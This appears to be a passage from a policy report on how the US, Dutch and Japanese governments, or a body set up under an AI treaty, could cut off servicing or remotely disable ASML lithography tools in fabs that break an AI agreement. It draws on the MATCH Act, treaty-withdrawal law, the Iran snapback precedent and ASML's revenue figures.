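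The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 comes closer to letting the president order a shutdown. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows the president to "direct and compel", as well as prohibit, the use of property in which a foreign national has an interest. That property includes a Chinese fab's scanner, and the power covers anyone subject to US jurisdiction, including Cymer. A president could therefore argue that the act authorizes an order to Cymer to disable the lasers in Chinese fabs, assuming that Cymer can reach them remotely, which nobody has publicly confirmed. The argument is untested, because presidents have used the act mainly to freeze assets and ban trade. It is much weaker for ASML's staff in Veldhoven, who are outside US jurisdiction even if some of their products are not.

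Washington could still apply pressure, for example by threatening to cut off Cymer's lasers unless ASML sent the disabling command. ASML would then have to choose between losing its American parts and exposing its managers to prosecution in the Netherlands, where an American order would not protect them. Its obvious course would be to ask the Dutch government for an order, but Dutch statutes do not clearly allow the government to give one.

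### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is the best available test of whether Washington can use these powers to impose a service ban that its allies also apply. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April. Each bill had sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 36 to 8.

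Under both bills, the Commerce and State departments would list, within 60 days of enactment, the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume, and the fabs to cut off. The equipment list would include all immersion DUV tools from the start, and the fabs would include any owned by Huawei, SMIC and several other Chinese companies. The two departments would then press allied governments to refuse licences for selling the listed equipment anywhere in China, and for all exports to the listed fabs and servicing there. If an ally had not done this after 150 days, Commerce would have to apply American controls to that country's exports.

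The sponsors wrote the definitions so that few tools would fall outside them. The bills cover foreign products with any American content, whereas the ordinary rule requires 25%. They also cover products containing chips presumably made with American technology, and every scanner contains many chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), like the Senate bill, exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, which spares the Korean memory-chip plants there. The exemption ends if ownership changes, so the ban would apply to those plants if the Chinese government seized them during a breakout.

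Baumgartner filed a softer version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives allies 240 days and requires a licence for servicing, but does not tell Commerce to refuse it. It also directs Commerce to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties. Its suggested ways to reach foreign service engineers include General Prohibition 10, an existing rule against servicing an item known to be involved in a violation of the export regulations. By "clarifying" how the prohibition applies, Commerce could try to reach engineers who are not American and carry no American parts.

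| | April bills | June amendment | Version reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required | US permission required |
| Expiry | Five years (House); none (Senate) | Five years | Not reported |

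#### The case for the bill and the Dutch reply

The bill's sponsors argue that American controls achieve little while allied companies continue doing business with China. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, presents the bill as a way to close gaps that China exploits because allies have not fully matched US controls. The sponsors are plainly right about servicing, since Lam's engineers had to leave fabs where ASML's still work. American toolmakers also reasonably complain that their own government has handicapped them against foreign rivals.

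FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports a service ban, argues that DUV tools need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and that ending it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". Fouquet is less optimistic and thinks others would take over the work. Even if FDD Action is right, a ban that began on the day of a breakout would leave the fabs running for long enough to matter. The sponsors' policy makes more sense as an attempt to start the decline now.

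The Dutch government objects to the US export control bill mainly because Washington would be setting rules for Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as quoted in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to play up the dispute, but the dispute is real. ASML also objects to the bill on commercial grounds.

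The Dutch government has repeatedly tightened its own controls on ASML since 2023, so it isn't opposed in principle to restricting Chinese fabs. It might well accept, under an agreement it had signed, a service ban that it would refuse as an American instruction. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of governments launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. It signed in the same week as it was lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act, which supports this reading. Japan had been among the first to sign. Members have promised to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, but the declaration does not oblige them to stop servicing anything.

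#### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips strengthened the China hawks in Congress, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). Senate leaders had already planned in July to add it, along with two bills on AI chips, to their version of the defence bill (Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

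On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the three bills, which seems to have removed the last obstacle in Congress. Drawing on Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Faisal also reports that negotiators kept the 150 days but softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban. By 4 December, Congress had not released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

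The Dutch are still trying to get the bill removed. Sjoerdsma called this the government's main priority and raised it with the other EU trade ministers. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, beside President Emmanuel Macron, who said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026, citing Reuters). Two days later Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

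Even if the ban became law, it might not be applied. The bills faced White House opposition in August, Semafor reported, and Reiners expects the administration to have discretion over how strictly it enforces them. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), which also relays Reuters reporting, reports that if the bill becomes law, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

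The EU could try to counter the MATCH Act with its Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The European Commission could propose adding the act to that list. If it were added, ASML would have to break either European or American law. Companies facing the same choice over US sanctions on Iran mostly obeyed Washington because they had more to lose in the American market, and ASML would probably do the same.

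#### What the dispute means for the threat

The bill would take effect slowly. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, and the extension in the April bills could move that to late August. China would spend those months buying parts. The sponsors know this, since the April bills allow an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. In a breakout, Washington would do better to use its existing powers, which the Senate bill expressly preserves.

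The softened servicing clause would serve an AI agreement better than the ban. If ASML needs an American licence to service Chinese fabs, Washington can threaten to withdraw the licence if a state breaks the agreement. A ban would end the service in advance and leave Washington with nothing left to threaten. A licence also expires, which would make the threat a little stronger, because servicing would stop unless Washington renewed it, though the tools would keep running.

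The drawback is that the United States would control the licence. Beijing might accept losing service if it breaks an agreement, but it would hardly accept that the United States alone decides whether it has done so. It would also worry that Washington might withdraw the licence for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute.

### What Japan can do

Japan's powers come from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of listed goods and technology. On 23 July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list, including immersion scanners. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations, though not for about 40 friendly countries and regions. Like the Dutch rules, Japan's do not name China.

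The list matters most for Nikon, the only company outside China besides ASML that makes immersion tools. Canon's scanners use older light sources and cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, though a fab can use them for the coarser ones. METI could refuse to license Nikon's sales of new immersion tools to a withdrawing state, as well as exports of listed parts and technology.

An international agreement would give Tokyo a firm legal basis for a full service ban. The act allows the government to require approval for exports, and for services that Japanese residents supply to foreigners, when this is necessary to carry out a treaty or to contribute to international efforts for peace. Japan has used these provisions for sanctions on North Korea and Russia. Without a treaty, the cabinet can decide that Japan's own peace and security require the measures, but it must then ask the Diet,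 Japan's parliament, to approve them within 20 days. In either case, the restrictions probably wouldn't cover a repair by a Japanese company's Chinese subsidiary using parts already in China, because neither the subsidiary nor its customer is resident in Japan. The Dutch licensing system has a similar gap.

Japan has shown that it can restrict exports quickly. On 1 July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, METI announced that exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea would need individual licences starting on 4 July. METI cited weak export management in South Korea, but few people there believed that was the reason.

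Tokyo has a lever that The Hague lacks because Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a scanner prints on. Resist keeps for months rather than years. Tokyo Electron also makes about nine in ten of the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop them after exposure, and almost every advanced scanner is paired with one. Even a working scanner is useless without resist and these machines. A Japanese embargo on resist might therefore slow a breakout sooner than the departure of ASML's engineers would, unless the withdrawing state had stockpiled it or its own suppliers had caught up.

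It is much less clear whether Tokyo would use any of this. According to ChinaTalk, Japan still allows its companies to service equipment in Chinese fabs even if they could no longer sell that equipment there. Under the MATCH Act, Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron would lose service income from a large market, and Nikon would lose the chance to pick up customers from ASML. A negotiator should treat Japanese participation as not yet secured and try to get it, preferably in writing.

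### If one supplier country acts alone

The US withdrawal of service has not stopped SMIC from making 7 nm chips. Engineers from Lam, KLA and Applied Materials stay away from restricted Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are still free to service their own machines.

If only one government acted, suppliers in the other countries could make up for some of the loss. If Washington stopped Cymer from supplying laser chambers but Japan did nothing, a fab could switch to Gigaphoton, the other big maker of these lasers, which is Japanese and whose products also work with ASML's scanners. Switching would take time and reduce the fab's output somewhat, but the tool would probably run again. If the Netherlands acted alone, American and Japanese companies could go on servicing the etching and deposition machines that multi-patterning depends on, and Nikon could offer new scanners and perhaps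 help with the old ones. If Japan acted alone, ASML would be willing to sell replacements for Nikon's tools, as far as Dutch licences allowed.

Each government is reluctant to act first because its own companies would lose business to foreign competitors while the fabs kept running. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington avoid this problem by binding other countries' companies, but it depends on the allies tolerating it. Dutch customs officers will not enforce an American rule that their own government rejects, and American investigators would have trouble finding out what an ASML engineer had done in Shanghai.

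Joint action would still not bind anyone outside the three governments' authority, such as independent engineers, dealers in used parts and Chinese toolmakers.

### If the United States withdraws

An agreement binding both Washington and Beijing would need to address what happens if the United States withdraws and its fabs begin forbidden production. The Commerce Department would not enforce the agreement against the president's policy. The most American law could offer is a statute containing the agreement's limits, which would remain binding after the president left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. A court could order a fab to comply, but the executive branch would still have to enforce the order.

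An order from outside the United States to disable the EUV tools in American fabs would have to come from The Hague, because ASML made them. The Dutch government would have no clearer statutory basis for remotely stopping a tool in Oregon than for stopping one in Shanghai. Even refusing service would be harder than it would be for China, because an EU-wide general authorisation covers most exports of listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States. ASML does not have to apply for each shipment, so the minister would have no application to refuse. Nor could a Dutch minister amend the authorisation, which is EU law. The Sanctions Act would be the better route, provided the agreement obliged its members to cut off service to a state in breach.

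Japan has a simpler procedure. In August 2019 its cabinet removed South Korea from the list of trusted export destinations, and the change took effect that month. The cabinet could in principle do the same to the United States, although the United States has promised to defend Japan.

If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop servicing American fabs, Washington would have ways to keep them running. ASML has factories in Connecticut and San Diego and thousands of American employees, many of whom service customers' machines. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews periodically, has allowed presidents to make companies accept national defence orders and fill them first. A president could use it to make ASML's American subsidiaries keep servicing Intel. The subsidiaries would have the parts and knowledge already in the country, a good deal more than ASML keeps in China.

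Washington could also retaliate against ASML by refusing to export Cymer's light sources. ASML needs them for new EUV tools and most of its DUV tools, so its own production could soon stop if the Dutch tried to shut down American fabs.

Since TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan, stopping the chips from leaving would be more effective than disabling scanners. The Taiwanese government licenses exports of strategic goods and could refuse to license shipments of AI chips to the United States. South Korea could do the same with the advanced memory that AI chips need, most of which comes from SK hynix and Samsung. Both governments rely on American military protection, and Taiwan relies on it against China in particular.

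Washington therefore has legal powers it can use over the service that Chinese fabs receive. The governments that might act against American fabs are U.S. allies, and they would have to defy Washington to do so. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for another guarantee against an American withdrawal, or reject a threat that in practice applied only to China.

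## What a treaty body could authorize

Beijing would not trust an American order to disable Chinese fabs, and the Dutch government has no clear power to order a remote stop. A treaty could help with both problems by setting up an international body to decide when a state had broken the agreement, and by obliging the toolmakers' governments to act on its decisions. No such body exists for AI. The best guides are a detailed draft treaty from 2025 and the record of nuclear agreements, in which governments have tried similar ideas.

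### Lithography tools in a draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agreement would ban very large training runs and put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres. An Executive Council would govern it and could act only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

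The draft covers lithography tools mainly in its trade rules. Its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" names lithography, and no party may sell or transfer such equipment without authorization. The enforcement articles apply less clearly to scanners. Article VII provides for remotely disabling AI chips when the council cannot verify how their owners use them, but not for disabling the machines that make chips. Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" to stop the development of superintelligence, including cyber operations, military strikes on AI hardware, and "physical disablement of specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". Since "AI hardware" here means computers and their supporting equipment, the article would cover remotely disabling a scanner only if the scanner counted as an enabling asset or the vendor's command counted as a cyber operation.

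It is also unclear whether making forbidden chips would trigger Article XII. A party needs credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence, and the draft presumes that aim only when someone breaks the limits on training. A state that restarted untracked chip production but had not begun a large training run could claim the chips were for weather forecasting. Negotiators who want to threaten to disable scanners should extend the presumption to untracked chip production.

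#### Who decides, and how fast

A party that suspects a breach can complain to the state concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complainant can then ask the council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the council approves it, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The council has no deadline for its decisions. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take protective actions.

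The word "recommend" in the draft would cause delay in The Hague, because the Dutch Sanctions Act requires a cabinet decree to implement a non-binding decision, while a quicker ministerial order is enough for a binding one. Replacing "recommend" with "require" could save more time than all the draft's short deadlines.

The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle because accused members do not have to abstain. Washington and Beijing could each block an inspection of its own fabs and any finding against itself. Article XII gets around this by letting any party act alone, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. This would give the Dutch government some legal cover to disable scanners but would not require it to.

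The Netherlands would not have a seat on the council at first. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands well. A seat would also suit the Dutch government, which insists on assessing the facts for itself.

The trade rule in Article VI provides the strongest control over scanners. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, needs the council's consensus, and the council must consider the risk that the recipient will withdraw. A single objection or a failure to decide blocks the transfer. The rule does not mention repairs, spare parts or software. If negotiators added them, Washington or Beijing could end outside service to the other's fabs by withholding consent. Beijing would gain a veto over ASML's deliveries to Intel. Washington would find that hard to accept, but it would give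 Beijing the kind of guarantee against an American withdrawal that allied export controls cannot.

### Finding a breach and ordering a response

A treaty body would have to establish that a state had broken the agreement before it could order a response. The June 2026 dispute over EUV tools shows how difficult this can be. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives in several meetings that Washington believed an EUV tool could be operating in China. Whether one is there should be easy to settle, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus.

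Nobody resolved the dispute between US officials and ASML. According to Gore-Langton, anonymous US officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not show Bloomberg any evidence because it was too sensitive. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. On 10 July, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the authorities step in when they have reason to, and that they had none at that point. He declined to say whether Washington had shared any information.

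If Washington had asked the Dutch to cut off service to Chinese fabs that summer, they would almost certainly have refused, because the two governments did not agree on what had happened. Neither government had to show its evidence to anyone else, and no inspector had the right to investigate.

The draft would provide inspectors, but China, as a council member, could veto their visit. It would also discourage states from handing over intelligence, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. American evidence of a hidden Chinese fab would go to the Chinese government, perhaps with clues about its source.

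An announced withdrawal is much easier to establish, because the state gives notice and may convert its fabs openly. The difficulty is then legal, since leaving an agreement does not in itself breach it.

### What survives a withdrawal

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that, unless a treaty says otherwise, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect, but remains answerable for what it did before. The UN Security Council applied the same principle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A state that complied with an AI agreement through its last day as a member and began forbidden production the next day would therefore not have violated the agreement.

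When a state breaks its obligations, others may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are permitted as a way of making it comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. As far as possible, it must also be reversible, so that normal relations can resume. Before taking one, a state should normally call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

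Service withdrawal may not need to be justified as a countermeasure. A government that has never promised to supply spare parts can refuse to license them, though it might have to invoke the national-security exception in world trade rules. A remote stop probably would need that justification, because it interferes with machines on another state's territory. If it counted as force, the law of countermeasures could not justify it.

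A software lock that left the scanner undamaged would meet the test of reversibility, but a command that ruined its optics would not. Proportionality is harder to judge because the same scanners also print chips for cars and phones. Stopping the tools in the offending fabs would be easier to defend than stopping every ASML machine in the country. The Netherlands would also need to be a party to the agreement. A breach of an arms-control treaty can injure every member, because each limits itself on condition that the others do. An AI agreement would probably work the same way.

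Countermeasures still require a breach, and a treaty can make it difficult for a state to withdraw without committing one. The draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either send its chip clusters and assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved places abroad or make them permanently inoperable. This clearly covers scanners. If they withdrew, China would have to send abroad or permanently disable about 343 immersion tools, and the United States would have to do the same with Intel's EUV machines.

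No state planning a breakout would comply. But if its scanners were still running when the year ended, it would have broken the agreement while still a member, and other states could respond after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

The draft also keeps Article XII in force against states that have left. The Vienna Convention lets parties agree on exceptions to the general rule, so such a clause could be valid, but a withdrawing state would surely dispute it. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. This is not a close parallel, because the council's power came from the UN Charter and North Korea was still a UN member.

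A binding Security Council decision would solve the problem of withdrawal for most states, but the United States and China can each veto one. The target may also ignore a decision that passes. In the Nautilus Institute's *Full text of UN Resolution 1874*, from 2009, the council demands that North Korea immediately retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea has never done.

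Other parties could instead argue that the withdrawal was invalid. Both the NPT and the draft let a state leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, treat this as a real limit. They criticize the American position of 2005 that members had a "sovereign right" to withdraw, apparently for any reason. North Korea justified its 2003 withdrawal by citing a military exercise and a dispute with inspectors, both from 1993. But the clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and no court has ever overruled such a decision.

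### Snapback: a trigger that no veto could stop

The UN sanctions on Iran show how to design a procedure that a veto cannot block. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. If a participant notified the council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. A participant with a veto could therefore restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not veto their return.

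France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). On 2 September China, Iran and Russia called the notice "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to send it by keeping some sanctions of their own and siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018.

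South Korea, which held the council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September, and the council voted on 19 September. The resolution got four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025), so no permanent member had to use its veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) gave the deadline as 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, and the sanctions returned that evening. The EU restored its own sanctions two days later.

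In June 2026 the UN Secretariat regarded the sanctions as in force, while Russia and China still maintained that nobody had validly triggered them. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the two were obstructing the committee that supervises the sanctions, and the council had to vote before it could meet on the subject. Iran's president had called the sanctions "unfair, unjust, and illegal". Iran stayed in the NPT but said it would suspend a new arrangement with the international inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

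The dispute over who could trigger the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could recur in an AI agreement. According to the United Nations' record of the September vote, China's delegate blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal and the "maximum pressure" policy that followed. The United States had tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, but most of the council said that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. China could similarly argue that American chip controls had broken an AI agreement first. The agreement's text should therefore state which existing export controls are compatible with it and who may give notice.

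Snapback would suit scanners better than it suited Iran. Sanctions on Iran need the cooperation of its customers, above all China, which buys most of its oil. Service for ASML's and Nikon's tools depends mainly on the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, which could all accept the trigger in advance. Refusing to recognize it would not get China's fabs any spare parts. Getting China to sign would be harder. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 for use against Iran, but no permanent member of the UN Security Council appears ever to have accepted such a procedure against itself.

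### The right to demand nuclear equipment back

Nuclear suppliers have claimed a right that resembles the threat to disable lithography tools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), the United States must normally secure a right of return before it agrees to significant civil nuclear trade with a state that has no nuclear weapons. Under this right, it can demand its material and equipment back if the state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that its nuclear programme is peaceful.

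In 2008 South Korea joined the United States in proposing that states leaving the NPT should return or eliminate the nuclear items they had acquired as members, according to Ford, a former US non-proliferation official. In 2009 Security Council resolution 1887 encouraged but did not oblige all suppliers to demand a right of return and to require that safeguards on supplied equipment continue after a state ended its safeguards agreement.

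No supplier seems ever to have used the right to recover a reactor. An undated Indian commentary, IDSA's *India and the US-India Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, says that nobody has ever moved a used reactor and that no American state would want one. It suggests that India should insist that the United States take back its reactors if India tested a bomb.

Governments have also avoided committing themselves to use the right of return. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, when the United States negotiated its nuclear agreement with India in 2007, the American negotiator Nicholas Burns called the right "a choice" and "not automatic". Carnegie also writes that the United States could apparently exercise it only during the one-year notice period before the agreement ended, a restriction found in no other American agreement of this type.

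The closest real test was in North Korea. Under a 1994 deal, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan began building two reactors there in return for a freeze on the North's nuclear weapons activity. The deal collapsed, and from 2003 North Korea barred the consortium from removing its equipment. The last staff left in January 2006, leaving behind about $44.5 million of facilities and equipment, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The Korea Times (2009) reported that the property included 93 heavy trucks and 190 other vehicles. The consortium insisted it still owned everything, but at the end of 2009 it was still waiting for a reply to its demands, according to UPI (2009).

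The consortium had more success withholding what it had not yet delivered. Under the deal, North Korea would receive the key nuclear components only after it fully complied with its safeguards obligations. It never complied and never got a working reactor. Withdrawing service has the same advantage, because the supplier still has the parts. Stopping a machine remotely is more like trying to recover the trucks, because the machine is on the other state's territory and its owner controls the network connection.

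### A notice period against the council's calendar

Suppose a state gives notice of withdrawal on 1 March 2027, and another party complains that morning that the withdrawing state is already converting its fabs. The table uses the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and assumptions where the draft sets none. The assumed times for the Dutch steps are a week for a ministerial order and four months for a cabinet decree.

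| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Notice of withdrawal and complaint | Assumed |
| 2 March | Withdrawing state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours (draft) |
| 6 March | Withdrawing state explains itself | Five days (draft) |
| 13 March | Council orders an inspection | One more week (assumed) |
| 14 March | Inspectors enter the fabs | 24 hours (draft) |
| 28 March | Council finds a breach and decides on a response | Two weeks (assumed) |
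| 31 March | A snapback would take effect without a council decision | 30 days from notice (Iran) |
| 4 April | Dutch minister bans service, if the council's decision is binding | One week (assumed) |
| 30 May | Exit under a 90-day notice period | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 28 July | Dutch cabinet bans service, if the council only recommends it | Four months (assumed) |
| 1 March 2028 | Exit under a 12-month notice period | Draft; the Outer Space Treaty also sets one year |

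With 12 months' notice and a binding decision, the fabs would go almost 11 months without outside service before the state was free to leave. That is long enough for some scanners to lose the precision that 7 nm chips require. With 90 days' notice, the fabs would go only eight weeks without service, and if the council only recommended a ban, the state would have left the treaty before the Dutch cabinet acted. A long notice period also helps the withdrawing state, which can use it to hoard parts and disconnect its tools from outside networks. The parties would have to restrict shipments of parts as soon as the state gave notice.

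If the withdrawing state were the United States or China, it could veto both the inspection and the finding, which would leave a snapback as the only collective measure in the table still available.

A state may also ignore the notice period. The NPT requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea declared its withdrawal effective immediately, arguing that it had served nearly all of its notice in 1993. If a state did the same on 1 March 2027, it would have left the treaty almost five weeks before the Dutch minister signed the ban, unless the minister had standing authority to act.

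## What the vendors would lose and who would be liable

ASML's staff would have to carry out the order to disable the tools, whichever minister signed it, and the company would bear the cost before any government did. It would lose Chinese revenue, which is fairly easy to estimate from its accounts, and face legal claims, which are much harder to estimate because its contracts are secret.

### The revenue at stake

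Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5bn, down from 36.1% in 2024, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report. In July, ASML (2026) forecast a share of about 20% for 2026. Zhang (2026) repeated that figure in October in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Because ASML's total sales are growing quickly, 20% would still be about €9bn. China's share of sales would thus have nearly halved between 2024 and 2026, but the amount ASML could lose there would have fallen by only about an eighth.

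The 2026 column below is based on forecasts of €44–45bn in total sales and about 50% growth in service and upgrades, from JRJ's Chinese financial news item *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €28.3bn | €32.7bn | €44–45bn |
| China's share | 36.1% | 29.1% | About 20% |
| Sales to China | €10.2bn | €9.5bn | About €9bn |
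| Service and upgrades, all countries | €6.5bn | €8.2bn | About €12bn |
| Service and upgrades in China, if its share were the same as for all sales | €2.3bn | €2.4bn | About €2.5bn |

The last row is probably too high. ASML doesn't publish service revenue by country, but it attributes much of the recent growth in that revenue to EUV tools, which China does not have. It also reports service and upgrades together. The two brought in €3.29bn of the company's €11.66bn revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which JRJ attributes to strong demand for upgrades that raise output. Chinese fabs need a Dutch licence for many of those upgrades. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts the usual estimate of ASML's yearly service revenue in China at $1bn to $1.5bn. New tools would then account for nearly €8bn of the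 €9bn.

Withdrawing service alone would cost ASML little. Its gross margin on service was 51% in 2025, so losing €1bn of service revenue a year would reduce gross profit by about €0.5bn, or about 2% of the gross profit implied by its 2026 forecasts. The high estimate in the table gives 5%. Losing all Chinese business would cost about a fifth of gross profit, if sales there earn the average margin.

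Which of these figures applies depends on what ASML is still allowed to sell when the state withdraws. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the council block any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so sales of new tools to China might have ended years before. If they hadn't, ASML would lose them along with the service revenue, since no government would ban repairs while licensing new scanners.

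If Chinese fabs gave up their delivery slots at ASML, other chipmakers would presumably take some of them, though not always for the same models. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports that demand exceeds capacity, and Fouquet expects the shortage to last until at least 2028. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion tools by 30% in 2027 and is studying a further increase. As recently as 2025, however, Chinese orders for DUV tools made up for weak demand elsewhere, according to ASML.

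ASML might not have that cushion when it needed it, because its customers are queueing as a result of investment in AI, and an agreement limiting AI would probably shorten the queue. An order that would do ASML little harm in 2026 could hurt it much more in a year when nobody was building large data centres.

Forecasts also differ on how long ASML's Chinese revenue would last if its tools were never disabled. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, expects domestic lithography tools to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. But Fouquet said in October that Chinese toolmakers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高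 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). If Moolenaar or Xiang is right, ASML would be giving up only a few more years of Chinese sales.

An order to disable fabs outside China would cost ASML far more than one aimed at Chinese fabs. In 2025, customers in Taiwan bought 25.5% of ASML's output and customers in South Korea bought 25.0%, over €8bn each. One customer, presumably TSMC, accounted for €7.8bn. If the United States withdrew and other governments tried to cut off its supply of AI chips by disabling the Taiwanese fabs that make them, ASML would be disabling its biggest customer's tools, and it might also lose its American lasers.

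### Costs that the accounts leave out

If ASML remotely stopped a machine in China, its other customers would be warier of its software updates. Dassen said in July that ASML now delivers much of its upgrade business through software, which customers like because it takes little machine time. After a remote stop, a fab might insist on testing each update, keep its tools off the network, or demand a contract that rules out any remote shutdown.

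Few of these customers could leave, since nobody else makes EUV tools. ASML's sales have risen by more than half since Bloomberg reported the remote-disabling capability in May 2024, which is some evidence that customers don't mind its existence. But that report concerned a possible invasion of Taiwan. Customers might react quite differently once ASML had used a remote stop against an owner who objected.

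Withdrawing service on a government's order would do less harm to trust, because chipmakers are already used to export licences. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea might stock more parts and train more of their own engineers. ASML warns investors that customers may do more servicing themselves or find other suppliers.

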